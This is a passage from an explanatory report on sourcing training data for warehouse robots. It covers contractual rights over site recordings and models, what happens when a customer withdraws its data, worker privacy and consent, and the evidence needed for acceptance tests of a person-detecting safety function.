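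First-person video is cheaper to collect because people wear a camera while they work. Ye and colleagues value its variety and real physics, but note that developers have to reconstruct the movements and convert them for a robot. A buyer should therefore ask about the accuracy of the reconstruction as well as the clarity of the video. The video can also show behavior that a robot arm should not learn, such as people brushing past coworkers in narrow aisles.

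Real workplaces provide the complexity that Zhang finds missing in collection centres. Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, told Yicai Global that robots should reach about 70 out of 100 in capability before they enter workplaces, where new data can raise them to 90 or more. Starting at 70 may be sensible for sorting parcels but would be unacceptable for detecting people.

### Who owns what a robot records at work

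Recording at customers' sites also raises the question of who may use the data. Recordings of the warehouse's aisles could reveal stock levels and working methods, and a shared model trained on the recordings may improve competitors' robots. In *Who Owns What Robots Learn?*, Stapp (2026) advises customers to settle four rights separately in the contract: rights to the source data, to training on that data, to any model made for the site, and to using that model in operation. Large buyers now negotiate over these points. Laws such as the EU Data Act affect access to the data, but Stapp says they often leave the vendor in control of the model.

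A dataset can lose its qualification if the robot maker had no right to use some of the data. Even if the episodes are accurate and cover the right situations, a customer who owns them could demand that the robot maker stop using them. An assessor should therefore check the contracts behind any safety-critical data before relying on the data.

Data withdrawal is harder to handle. A customer might supply 300 of the 1,000 examples of crouching workers used to train a detector, then leave and ask for its data back. Stapp describes data from one site as blending into the shared model, with no straightforward way to measure or unlearn that site's contribution.

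If the robot maker deletes the recordings but keeps the detector, the detector works as before and its test results remain valid, but neither the assessor nor accident investigators can inspect almost a third of its training data. If the robot maker retrains the detector without those examples, the detector may miss more people, and the acceptance tests have to be repeated. Techniques that try to remove the influence of selected data without full retraining also change the network, so they require new tests too. All of these options affect every site that uses the shared detector, including those of customers who had no part in the dispute.

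A contract can prevent much of this. It could let the robot maker keep a sealed copy of the withdrawn data solely for safety assessment and accident investigation. The robot maker could also train a separate add-on to the VLA on each site's data, so that when a customer leaves, only that customer's add-on is taken out of service. The simplest solution for the detector is to train it only on data that no customer can withdraw.

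### The people in the recordings

Workers who appear in the recordings have their own rights, which their employer can't waive for them. In the EU, someone who has consented to the use of identifiable recordings can withdraw that consent at any time. Regulators also doubt that employees can consent freely when their employer asks, so a signed form from every worker in the warehouse may not be enough. The company can sometimes rely on a legal ground other than consent, but then workers may be able to object.

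This affects the most useful safety data first, because an episode can teach a robot to stop for a person only if a person appears in it. A company that wants to avoid privacy problems has good reason to blur these episodes, delete them or record when nobody is around. Blurring may also prevent outsiders from examining the data a model learned from. For example, AIRoA blurred videos for its public release but trained its own model on a separate internal collection.

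Deleting recordings can also leave too little test evidence. The acceptance test for the hidden crouching worker needed 600 approaches without a miss, and the plan provided 616. If 22 people each acted out all 28 scenes and one of them later had their recordings deleted, an assessor could review only 588 approaches. That would be 12 fewer than required, even though the detector would work as well as before.

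For safety-critical scenes, hiring actors is better than filming the warehouse's own staff. The agreement with the actors can state that the recordings will be used to train and test a safety function, and specify how long the company will keep them and who may inspect them. The team should also record more approaches than it needs, since some actors may still have a legal right to have their recordings deleted.
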